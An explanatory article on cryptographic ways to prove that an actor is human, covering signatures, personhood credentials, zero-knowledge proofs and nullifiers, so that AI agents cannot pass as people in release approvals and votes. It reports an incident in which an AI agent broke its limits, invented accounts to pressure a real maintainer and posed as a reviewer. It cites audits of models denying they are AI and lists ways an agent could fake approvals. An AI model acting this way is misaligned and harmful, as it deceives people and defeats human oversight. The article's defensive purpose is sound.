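# Cryptographic proof of actor type: keeping AI agents from passing as humans in oversight and voting

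## What is an actor-type claim, and which decisions depend on it?

An actor-type claim is a statement about whether the party acting in a computer system is a human, an AI agent or other software. Organisations need such claims wherever a decision counts only if a person makes it. A company may want a second engineer to read a change before the software ships. An association may give each member one vote. Online services ask an account's owner to consent before another program gets access, and that consent means little if the program can give it in the owner's place.

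Systems built for people mostly did not need to record the actor's type. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoulAuth*, a design for an identity system shared by people and AI, point out that a person usually reaches a service through a few accounts, so account, login and person closely match. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define AI agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. Many agents break this match because they use keys and passwords that belong to somebody else. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. The rest run them on shared API keys (in effect, passwords for programs) or on credentials inherited from human staff. The figure is second-hand, but wherever agents use staff credentials, an employee's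 name in a log may refer to the employee or to an agent.

### A release that needs two people

Software release is a good example because a published rule explicitly requires humans. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software against tampering on its way from author to user. The strictest level in SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch, which is a line of development that the organisation guards, such as the one it releases from. The two can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Automation has a separate role, the "trusted robot".

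Suppose an AI agent at a software company has written a change, and Ana and Ben are the reviewers. If Ana had written it, only Ben would need to approve it, because she would count as the other trusted person. The agent is not a trusted person, so its authorship doesn't count and both Ana and Ben must approve. Ana has approved the change, but Ben has not yet opened it.

The author's type matters here as much as the reviewers' does. If the agent uploads its work under Ana's account, the record shows a human author, and Ben's approval alone is enough to release the code, even if Ana never read it. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, from an earlier version of the specification, describes a related trick in which a reviewer who also controls a robot account can write the change with one account and approve it with the other. It suggests barring bots from contributing and reviewing, or requiring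 more human reviews when they do.

SLSA's guidance on robots is somewhat inconsistent. The *Source* requirements let an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from review, but the earlier threats page treats such a robot as an opening for attackers, who need only compromise it to submit without review. The company in this example grants no exemption.

### What a signature proves

Ben's approval has to reach the release system as data, and anyone can type "Ben approves". The usual protection is a digital signature, which starts from a key pair: two mathematically linked values, one private and one public. Ben keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key freely. To sign a message *m*, such as "I approve change 812", Ben's software condenses it with a hash function *H* into a short digest and combines the digest with the private key. The result is the signature *σ*, which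 anyone with the public key can check:

*σ* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *σ*) = accept or reject

The check fails if anyone alters a character of the message or signs it with another key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a project page of the US standards institute NIST, a valid signature therefore gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. But the release system confirms only that the signature matches the public key filed under Ben's name. Whether Ben himself signed depends on who else could use the private key, and NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) states that the security of the whole scheme depends on keeping that key secret.

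The two formulas don't describe the holder of the private key. NIST's glossary entry *Signatory* defines the signatory as the "entity" that generates a signature using a private key, and an entity can be a person, a server or an AI agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) builds an identity scheme for agents on this basis. Its example, AgentX, has its own identifier and private key, and any action it signs passes verification. This protects AgentX against impersonators who lack the key, but it also makes an agent's signature mathematically as valid as a person's.

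A valid signature under Ben's public key proves that something with access to his private key signed this exact message. That may have been Ben, or an agent running on his laptop if the signing program there responds to any software that calls it. NIST's standard describes signatures as evidence for third parties, since a signatory cannot easily disown one later. If the agent signed the message, the signature would still be treated as evidence that Ben did.

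Linking a key to a human requires an issuer, a party that checks the key's owner and vouches for what it found. The issuer signs a claim. Gaia-X's *Claim*, a glossary entry based on the work of the web standards body W3C, describes a claim as a statement about a subject in the form subject, property, value, such as "this account, actor type, human". The verifier, here the release system, checks the signed claim before relying on it. Certificates and tokens are two common containers for claims. A certificate binds a public key to a name or other facts about its holder, often for months or years. A token is usually short-lived, and a program presents it with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Entity Profiles* (Mora, Dingle and McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to the OAuth protocol for granting programs limited access, proposes a type field for tokens, with values such as "user" for a human and "ai_agent"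 for an AI agent.

The issuer's signature has the same limit as Ben's. It proves that the issuer's key signed the claim, but the claim may still be wrong. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of the standard that W3C finalised in May 2025, states that "verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". A personnel department that met Ben in person and a website that asked him to tick a box marked "I am human" can both issue claims with valid signatures, so the verifier has to know which of them issued the claim. The verifier also cannot assume that any party is a person, because a machine can be the issuer, holder or verifier, as Dublin Core's *verifiable credentials* notes.

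### Four facts behind one approval

Before the release system counts Ben's approval, four things have to be true, and a single signed claim rarely covers all of them:

- Type: the actor is a human being.
- Uniqueness: the actor counts once, however many accounts or keys they have.
- Presence: the actor performed this particular act.
- Authority: the actor was entitled to perform it.

The clearest distinction is between an actor's type and its authority. SLSA has a role for the "untrusted person", a human who may comment on a change but not approve it, and its trusted robots have authority without being human. Wang and colleagues' identity system records whether an actor is a human or an AI in a core entry that ordinary profile edits cannot change. It leaves permissions to other systems, so a successful login establishes who the actor is without granting any permissions.

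Uniqueness fails when Ana opens a second account and approves twice. Both accounts belong to a human, so both pass a type check. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* addresses this by having the software producer map every account to a distinct trusted person, which a company can do from its staff list. An open online vote has no such list, so one party can gain influence by using many accounts to pose as many people, which is called a Sybil attack.

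AI agents also make uniqueness harder to prove. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which deals with AI agents on blockchains, notes that existing proofs that a participant is a unique person rely on biometrics or social connections. Neither works for an agent, since its operator can easily copy it. The paper suggests substitutes such as model fingerprints, statements from operators or a deposit that a cheat would forfeit, but finds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct from one another. If a human-only vote wrongly accepts one agent as human, thousands of copies of it may soon vote too.

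Presence is the fact that people most easily take for granted. An issuer examines Ben once, perhaps on his first day of work, and signs a claim that his account belongs to a human. If an agent clicks the approval button two years later in a browser where Ben is logged in, the claim is still true, and Ben still has one account and may approve releases, but the agent gave the approval. Even a personhood credential, which shows that an issuer enrolled its holder as a real person without revealing which one, has this gap unless something also shows that the holder is present when it is used. Some passkeys, the login keys that phones and laptops store, narrow the gap by adding signed evidence that someone touched or unlocked the device.

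Together, the four facts do not show that Ben read the change. SLSA's earlier threats page lists blind approval by a reviewer as a threat that the specification does not address. Actor-type claims can establish that a human made a decision, but not how good the decision was.

### Credentials for people, labels for machines

The two basic ways to show a verifier an actor's type are to give people credentials that prove they are human and to label machines as machines.

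Labels are attractive because they put the burden on the companies that build and run agents, and people can go on as before. They are also useful outside human-only decisions. Chan and colleagues describe IDs for particular running agents that would include certified facts about the agent's behaviour and a link to the person or company responsible for it, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. A website could use such an ID to give agents a separate entrance, or to find someone to complain to. But Chan and colleagues concede that an agent ID helps only if other parties recognise it, and that identity information attached as metadata can be removed.

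Stripping defeats the purpose of an "ai_agent" label in release approvals and votes. If a release system rejects every approval with that label and accepts the rest, an agent can get its approval counted by leaving the label out. A signature makes changes to a label detectable, but it can't force an agent to present one. The release system can't distinguish an agent that dropped its label from a person who never had one, so it would block only the agents that keep their labels.

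An AI agent that wants to pass as human has a reason to omit a machine label, but an actor that omits a human credential loses the vote. In a decision reserved for people, a verifier therefore has to require proof of human status and treat any actor without it as not human. An agent then gains nothing by omitting its machine label, because the verifier refuses it either way.

Current proposals only partly protect human-only decisions. Mora and colleagues recommend conservative or default-deny treatment when the type field is missing, but only if the issuer has advertised support for it. Otherwise, services should not penalise the omission, and the draft notes that they may have to accept the many existing tokens that lack such fields. This is a sensible compromise for general access control, where a strict rule would lock out a lot of legitimate older software. In a human-only decision, however,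 it could let through an approval with no type field because the issuer never advertised support. Most issuers probably fall into this group for now, since another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify an acting party's type.

The strict rule turns away real people who have no credential. This is hardly a problem at the software company, where there are two reviewers and the personnel department knows both. In a public vote, the rule could exclude anyone without the right document or phone, so some organisers will reasonably hesitate to adopt it. But if they accept unlabelled voters, they cannot promise that every vote came from a human.

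Labels are still useful as a second layer, particularly where the issuer assigns them itself. Under Mora and colleagues' draft, a program's own declaration must not determine the type recorded for a token's subject, so an agent registered as an agent cannot change its label by declaring a different type. This protection covers only accounts that the issuer correctly identified in the first place.

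### How the agent could supply Ben's approval

The release is still one approval short. The agent may be under an attacker's control, or it may simply be pursuing an instruction to get the change shipped. It could supply the missing approval in several ways:

- New account: it registers as "Carla" and approves under that name.
- Borrowed session: it presses the approve button in a browser where Ben is logged in.
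- Stolen key: it copies Ben's private key and signs the approval itself.
- Forged label: it presents a token that marks its own account as human.

The rule for unlabelled actors stops Carla, who has no proof of being human (and no authority to approve releases). If an agent forges a label by making the token itself, the forgery fails because the issuer's signature will be missing or wrong. But a false label works if a careless issuer signs it, so preventing this depends on how that issuer checks applicants.

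An agent using Ben's borrowed session or stolen key is harder to catch. The release system receives an approval from Ben's account or with his valid signature, and every claim on file about Ben is true. A stricter check that Ben is human wouldn't help, because he is. The system needs to verify that Ben is present, and it can do so only with evidence created at the moment of approval, by some means that the agent cannot operate.

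## Why is it not enough to ask, or to test behaviour?

Cryptographic evidence takes effort to set up, so it is reasonable to try easier checks first. A release system could ask whoever is approving a change whether they are human, or look for signs of a machine in how they write and click. A July 2026 incident, in which an AI agent posed as several different people to a real software reviewer, is a useful case for judging these checks.

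### An agent that invented its own supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, it made 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that developers use to block help with hacking. The report's opening mentions one challenge, but the report later describes two simulated networks, one old and one new. The technical paper also refers to two challenges, in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes.

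AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so Mythos 5 created accounts under invented identities and used them to pressure the maintainer. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, a second account, posing as an unconnected person, claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

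That second account was in effect a fake second reviewer, and the agent didn't have to steal anyone's key to create it. At the software company, the release system would ignore such an account because it has no authority to approve. Open-source projects are more vulnerable because strangers routinely comment on changes, and a busy maintainer may give their opinions some weight.

AISI concedes that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits, although the agent also broke the limits in runs where it had what it needed. Outside experts disagree about how significant this is. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses the permissive conditions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo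 Research, is more worried, because several developers have seen similar behaviour despite having strong commercial reasons to prevent it. On either view, the agent deceived people without being told to, because deception looked useful for its task. An agent that needs one more approval to finish its work could have the same reason to pose as Ben.

In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to check whether the case was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs, and two of them never did. These rates are hard to apply to real settings. Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models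 often suspected their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved better.

The incident also included a mistake about actor type in the opposite direction, when Mythos 5 described the human maintainer as simulated. One argument it often made in the replays was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues call this inference invalid, because a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Anyone who screens accounts for traces of AI has this problem too. Ben may well use an AI tool to draft his review comments, and the comments alone won't show whether he or the tool decided to approve.

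### Asking "are you an AI?"

The simplest check is to ask an actor whether it is an AI. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 measured how often AI models answer truthfully. Most of these audits varied the system prompt, which is the set of instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, asked six text models 20 versions of the question. They combined each version with 35 system prompts and repeated every combination 10 times, for 7,000 cases per model. Some prompts described a helpful assistant, others gave the model a human name and age, and the harshest also forbade it to say it was an AI.

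*RealityTest* (2026), also from AISI, used questions from the public. The researchers described ambiguous situations to 784 people from 49 countries and asked what they would say next if they wanted to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They collected 3,152 replies in five languages and put the direct questions among them to 17 text models and 6 speech models.

The other two audits were narrower. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, told three models to keep up a human persona, then gave each model five direct challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) asked indirectly. It assigned professions such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser to 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, asked how they had acquired their expertise, and counted the answers that acknowledged being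 an AI. Its main audit covered 19,200 responses.

The table shows how often the models disclosed that they were AI.

| Audit | Neutral instructions | Assigned a role | Told to conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues | near 100%, with one exception | under 50% in most models | under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, best models only | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |
| Diep | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | not tested |
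| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Most of these models can say that they are AI, but whether they do depends heavily on their instructions, and also on the model. Across all the text models in *RealityTest*, disclosure rates in an assigned role ranged from 8% to 92%. Two models from the same company, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, had rates of 13% and 86%. The wording of the question explained even more of the variation than the choice of model did.

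Instructions can also raise disclosure. When Diep told the models playing a neurosurgeon to answer honestly about their true nature, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. But such an instruction works poorly against an operator who doesn't want the model to disclose. When Gausen and colleagues placed an instruction to disclose before their harshest prompts, the rate stayed below 25%.

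This is a serious problem for approvals and votes because whoever runs the agent writes its instructions. An operator who wants an agent's approval to count as human can add one sentence telling it to say it is human. The release system would then get the same answer from the agent as from Ben.

Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should train models to disclose that they are AI, so that companies using the models can't remove the disclosure as they could remove a label on a website. This would probably protect many people from scams built on commercial products. It would protect human-only decisions less, because an attacker could choose a model that still lies or retrain an open-weight one. The approach also depends on somebody asking whether they are dealing with an AI. Only 31% of the replies in *RealityTest* asked this directly, and nobody asks it when an approval is given by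 clicking a button.

A verifier may learn little about what an agent will do next, even from a truthful answer. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the July incident from a summary of the agent's earlier work, with simulated tools in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model continue or questioned it about its target. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but when allowed to continue, it carried on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16. Five of the six other models showed a similar gap, though for some it depended on how the researchers phrased the question. An agent might likewise admit to being an AI when questioned and still click "approve" in Ben's browser while working on its task.

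### Telling people and machines apart in conversation

A verifier could ignore what the other party claims and judge how it talks. The Turing test measures how well people do this. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to pick the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) found that three suitably prompted AI systems passed as the human at least half the time, so the judges did no better than guessing. The conversations were short and in English.

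Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected judges to do better in Finnish, which is less common in training data and has a spoken form that differs markedly from the written one. In May 2026, 36 people in Finland each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. They could ask anything, they had at least three rounds, and the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. The researchers summarise such results with an identification ratio:

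(correct − incorrect) / all verdicts = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and 0 is what guessing would produce.

Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, which helps explain the result. In rounds they decided on language, the ratio fell to −0.35, worse than guessing. Judges did better when they asked about personal experience (0.14) or probed known weaknesses of language models (0.29), so some skill is possible, and a sample of 36 is too small to rule out a moderate overall advantage for the judges. But model weaknesses change with each release, so a reviewer who learned to spot them last year may be relying on outdated cues.

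An earlier experiment had a very different outcome. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant misidentified the model, so people can sometimes tell a model from a human. The difference is probably due in part to their use of GPT-4, which is far older than ChatGPT 5.2, and the stricter format may also have contributed.

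But a human-only decision needs a check that succeeds much more than occasionally. In the three-party game, every judge who picks the model as the human also labels a real person as the machine. If the 36 Finnish judges had been screening voters, 16 would have admitted the AI and turned away the human. They also had far more evidence than most verifiers do, since an approval may be a single click and a ballot a single mark.

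### CAPTCHAs and attention checks

Websites have long used automatic tests to tell people from programs. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as picking out certain images, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. CAPTCHAs are no longer reliably hard for programs. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data*, a review from August 2025, reports that high-end bots can now solve them and answer open-ended questions. The review also cites a study in which people recognised AI-written text only 40.45% of the time.

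AISI's work gives mixed evidence. During the real incident, the agent opened more than one account on the code-hosting site GitHub, so any sign-up checks it met there did not keep it out. In the later simulations, practical barriers such as a CAPTCHA stopped some runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave such obstacles, more than concern about harm, as its main reason for not completing an attack. But these obstacles were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have solved a real CAPTCHA.

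Even if no machine could solve a CAPTCHA, a solved one would be weak evidence that a human gave the approval that followed. It would show only that a person solved the puzzle. An agent could ask its operator, or a stranger, to solve it and then submit the approval itself.

Online surveys have the same problem as votes, because each response should come from a different real person. Researchers often add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, a comment from January 2026, points out that these checks were meant to catch careless or confused humans. Language models follow complex instructions reliably, and agents can now complete and submit whole forms cheaply and without tiring.

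Checking who the participants are doesn't fully solve the problem, because a verified human can still submit an answer that a model wrote. Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, advertises that its participants are all human and have passed an ID check. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (June 2026) reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that a participant used AI.

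Survey researchers can often live with a few false responses. Approvals and close votes are less forgiving, particularly when an agent can try again. Suppose a behavioural test catches 95% of attempts by agents and wrongly rejects 2% of people (both figures are invented for illustration). If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This comes to about 64% after 20 attempts and over 99% after 100. In a ballot of 10,000 members, the same test would turn away about 200 real people. Making the test stricter would catch more agents, but it would usually reject more people too.

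A digital signature doesn't have this weakness. An agent without the private key gains practically nothing from repeated attempts or from imitating Ben's writing well. An organisation can also control access to a key much more easily than it can control the abilities of future models.

### What disclosure laws add

Some governments already require machines to identify themselves. *RealityTest* cites two such laws: California's BOT Act, in effect since 1 July 2019, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 and sets transparency duties for companies that provide or deploy certain AI systems. Gausen and colleagues note that both laws offer little guidance on what reliable disclosure should look like in a live conversation.

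The laws give honest companies a reason to label their systems and give authorities someone to pursue when a company fails to. Speaking about agents in general, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people create them and set their tasks, so people have to take responsibility for what the agents do.

Even where the law requires AI agents to be disclosed, a missing disclosure doesn't show that an actor is human, any more than a missing machine label does, because an operator can break the law. A fine months later may deter other operators, but it comes after the software has shipped.

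An operator's good intentions are not enough either, because an operator can't disclose an account it doesn't know its agent has opened. AISI, the operator in the July incident, was a government safety institute that had no wish to deceive anyone. It learned about the agent's activity only after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

### Where behavioural tests still help

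Audits of disclosure are a good way to evaluate products. A company choosing a model for customer service can compare how different models respond when a customer asks whether they are human. Diep's results suggest testing the models under the instructions the company plans to use, because nearly perfect scores under neutral instructions did little to predict how a model would answer in a professional role.

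Behaviour is also useful for raising an alarm. AISI's general monitoring picked up the strange traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has since begun to add real-time monitoring of evaluations. A release system could similarly hold an approval that arrives two seconds after a long change appears, or at an hour when Ben is normally asleep. False alarms are tolerable here because they only require a phone call to Ben, whereas a test that decided who may vote would disenfranchise people by mistake.

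Checking the work itself may matter most. The people who stopped the malicious change in July didn't need to know whether its author was human. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused it. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that in those cases no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

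Odd behaviour is therefore a good reason to investigate Ben's approval, but the release system shouldn't count the approval as human because the behaviour looks normal. It needs evidence that the agent cannot produce by imitating a person, starting with a credential that shows its holder is a person.

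## How can a credential prove that its holder is a human being?

To get a personhood credential, an applicant proves once to an issuer that they are human, using physical evidence that is hard for software to fake. When they later vote or make an oversight decision, they use cryptography to prove that they passed this check. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024), the founding proposal, relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. The cryptographic part dates from the 1980s, when researchers first proposed anonymous credentials, which prove one fact about their holder and nothing else.

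Proof that someone is human is more useful to an open-source project than to the software company, which hardly needs it because it already knows Ana and Ben. Strangers take part in an open-source project, so the agent in the July incident could invent supporters there. Suppose such a project allows each person one account on its discussion forum. Dana, a volunteer, wants to review code there under a pseudonym. She has to show that she is a person with no other account, and she would rather not give her name.

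### From enrolment to credential

Dana first needs an issuer, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company. A typical system works like this:

1. Dana gives the issuer evidence that she is a person, such as a passport or a scan of her iris.
2. The issuer searches its records for an earlier enrolment by the same person and refuses a second one.
3. Dana's phone generates a long random secret *s* and computes a commitment *C* = *H*(*s*), the hash of that secret. It sends *C* to the issuer and keeps *s*.
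4. The issuer signs *C*, or adds it to a public list of valid commitments.
5. When the forum asks for proof, the phone proves that it holds the secret behind a valid commitment, without revealing the secret or the commitment.

The issuer never sees *s*. If it did, it could pose as Dana and recognise her wherever she used the credential. Designs differ in the details. *BioBind* (2026), which ties a biometric check to private logins, computes the commitment from both an identifier and the secret. Adler and colleagues sketch a version with key pairs, in which each new holder may add exactly one public key to the issuer's list.

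To refuse a second application from Dana, the issuer must record that she enrolled, but it doesn't need to record which credential she received. It can mark her ID number as used and store nothing that connects the number to *C*. Even then, Adler and colleagues warn that a detail such as the time of issue could link the two.

This separation causes a problem if Dana loses her phone, because the issuer doesn't know which commitment to cancel. If it gives her a new credential without cancelling the old one, she has two. Short expiry dates limit how long both are valid, but they require more frequent renewals. Alternatively, the issuer can keep an encrypted link between person and credential, which makes recovery easier but gives Dana less privacy.

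### Proving it without showing it

The proof in step 5 is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *ShadowPath* (2026), a design for checking whether an issuer has cancelled a credential, gives the usual formal description. Everyone can see the statement *x*, only the prover knows the value *w*, called the witness, and a rule *R* tests whether *w* fits *x*. The prover has to show that the test succeeds, written *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1. For Dana, *x* includes the issuer's list and *w* includes her secret. A sound system accepts a proof only if the prover has a valid witness, and the verifier learns nothing about *w* beyond what the statement already implies.

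A person can prove that they know a number without revealing it. Schnorr's protocol, a textbook example, does this in three messages. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Dana's private key is *w* = 7, and her public key is *y* = 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

1. Dana picks a random number *r* = 4 and sends *t* = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, *c* = 3.
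3. Dana computes *z* = *r* + *cw* = 4 + 21 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so she can send *z* = 3 instead.

The verifier checks that 2ᶻ = *t* × *y*ᶜ modulo 23. Both sides come to 8, so it accepts.

The random *r* hides *w*, because any value of *w* could have led to the same *z*. A cheat who doesn't know *w* can prepare a *t* that works for only one challenge. Anyone who could answer two different challenges, *c* and *c*′, for the same *t* could calculate *w* from the answers *z* and *z*′ as (*z* − *z*′)/(*c* − *c*′), so they would in effect know it already. With these toy numbers, a cheat would guess the challenge correctly one time in 11, and could also easily find *w* from *y*. Real systems use numbers so large that neither attack is practical.

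Dana can't use this protocol as it is on the forum, because the same *y* would identify her everywhere she showed it. Her phone instead proves that she knows the secret behind *some* entry on the issuer's list. If the list has 10,000 entries, the forum learns that she is one of 10,000 people. *ShadowPath* adds a proof that the issuer has not revoked the entry, again without revealing which entry it is.

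### One code per context

So far, nothing stops Dana from proving the same statement twice and opening two accounts. The forum needs to recognise a repeated use without recognising Dana, and a nullifier makes this possible:

*N* = PRF(*s*, context)

A pseudorandom function (PRF) always produces the same output from the same secret and context, but to anyone without the secret, its outputs look random and unrelated. The context is a public label, such as "forum registration". Dana's phone sends *N* and a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know a secret *s* whose commitment is on the issuer's list, and *N* = PRF(*s*, context)." If the proof didn't cover the second half of the statement, she could make up a new *N* each time.

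Suppose Dana also answers an association's online poll, as does another member, Eli. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Holder | Context | Nullifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | forum registration | 4f9a |
| Dana, second attempt | forum registration | 4f9a |
| Dana | association poll | c07e |
| Eli | association poll | 1b83 |

The forum finds 4f9a already in its records and refuses the second account. If the forum had applied this rule to the July agent, the agent would have needed a different enrolled person's secret for every supporter it invented.

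Suppose the forum and the association compare their records to find out who Dana is. If the same 1,000 people used both services, any of the 1,000 poll codes could belong to the same person as 4f9a, and without Dana's secret nobody can do better than a one in 1,000 guess. The issuer can't help them, since it doesn't have the secret either. But this protects only the credential, and Adler and colleagues note that ordinary tracking, for example through Dana's browser, could still connect the two visits.

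The input to the function must be secret. *zk-X509* (2026), which builds anonymous proofs on existing digital certificates, explains that if a nullifier came from the certificate's public key, the banks and government portals that see this key in normal use could compute the holder's nullifiers and track the holder. The design therefore derives the nullifier from a signature that only the private key can produce.

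The Ethereum Foundation warns that too broad a context lets services link their users, while too narrow a context lets people get around the limit. In its example, a service that allows one session per person per day puts its own name, the action and the date into the context, so the code changes at midnight. If the forum included the chosen username in its context, Dana would get a new code for every username and could open as many accounts as she liked.

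Developers can also make simpler mistakes. A repeated proof is still mathematically valid, so the service has to store used codes and check each new one against them, as the sample code in Nethermind's *Nullifier tracking* shows. World, an identity start-up co-founded by OpenAI's chief Sam Altman, documents two values with similar names. Its ordinary nullifier depends on the user, the service and the action, and reveals duplicates. The "session nullifier" does not guarantee uniqueness, so a forum that stored it by mistake would let the same person register repeatedly.

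### What the system must guarantee

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential system. The issuer must aim to give each person only one credential. This means checking for duplicates at enrolment and limiting theft and transfer with expiry dates or repeated checks. The holder must also be able to use a different pseudonym with each service, so that nobody can trace or link the holder's activity, even if the issuer and the services work together.

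That level of privacy makes the credential a poor fit for some human-only decisions. When someone signs a contract with a national ID card such as Estonia's, the signature shows which cardholder signed. The release system needs this kind of evidence from Ben, because it has to verify that he in particular is allowed to approve. A proof that *some* enrolled person approved would show that the approver was human, and the nullifier would help prevent the same person from being counted twice, but neither would show that the approver was authorized.

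The 2024 requirements are in prose, so people can disagree about whether a given system meets them. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, preprint, February 2026, revised June 2026) states the goals as "ideal functionalities". An ideal functionality describes an imaginary, perfectly honest party that does the job correctly. Cryptographers then try to prove that an attacker gains nothing more from the real protocol than from this imaginary party. The properties the paper defines include authenticated personhood, Sybil-resistance and unlinkability across contexts. The last two roughly match the two requirements of 2024.

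Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest to uniqueness and basic attributes such as age. The framework adds "verifiable relationship credentials", which people issue to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings. Choudhuri and colleagues give constructions that combine the two with zero-knowledge proofs. On the forum, Dana might prove that she is a unique person and that three existing maintainers have worked with her, without naming herself or them.

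Open-source developers are already considering proofs of personhood. In their conference talk *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* on 7 October 2026, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) proposed them for the Linux kernel, whose maintainers need to know whether they can trust a contributor. Montgomery also co-authored the framework. The talk's description mentions the XZ Utils compromise, in which a contributor spent years earning trust before planting a backdoor, and North Korean developers who get hired under false names. Personhood credentials alone would do little about either problem, since a North Korean developer is a real person. Relationship credentials would help more, but a patient attacker can earn those too.

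The formal definitions make a protocol easier to check and may reveal errors that would be missed in an informal argument. But they rely on authorities to decide who is a unique person. If an authority enrols someone twice, the two credentials will count as two people. *BioBind* likewise notes that its limit of one nullifier per person and application holds only if each person was enrolled only once.

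### Three ways to enrol

Most of the security therefore depends on steps 1 and 2, which issuers can carry out in three main ways. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) proposes that proof of personhood should be inclusive, equal, secure and private, but no current method does well on all four standards.

| Method | What it assumes | What a second credential takes | Who is left out |
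|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | Honest scanners and accurate matching | Another living person's eyes, or a compromised scanner | People far from a scanner, people with some eye disorders, people who refuse |
| Government document | One document per person, which the issuer can authenticate | A second genuine document, a borrowed one or a good forgery | People without papers |
| Vouching | Members who vouch honestly and know whom they vouch for | A second social circle, or members willing to lie | Newcomers and people with few contacts |

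World ID, the credential from World, is the best-known system that uses the iris. In the original process, as described in Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci fi dystopia*, the user's phone creates a key pair, and a scanner called the Orb links the public key to a numerical code computed from the user's iris. The system compares this code with earlier ones to check whether the person has already enrolled. Dock's *Inside World ID how proof of human works video and takeaways*, a summary of a talk by a World ID speaker, adds that the Orb uses infrared and other sensors to check that a live person is present, and signs its output. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, World released version 4.0 in April 2026. This version ties the credential to an account instead of a single device.

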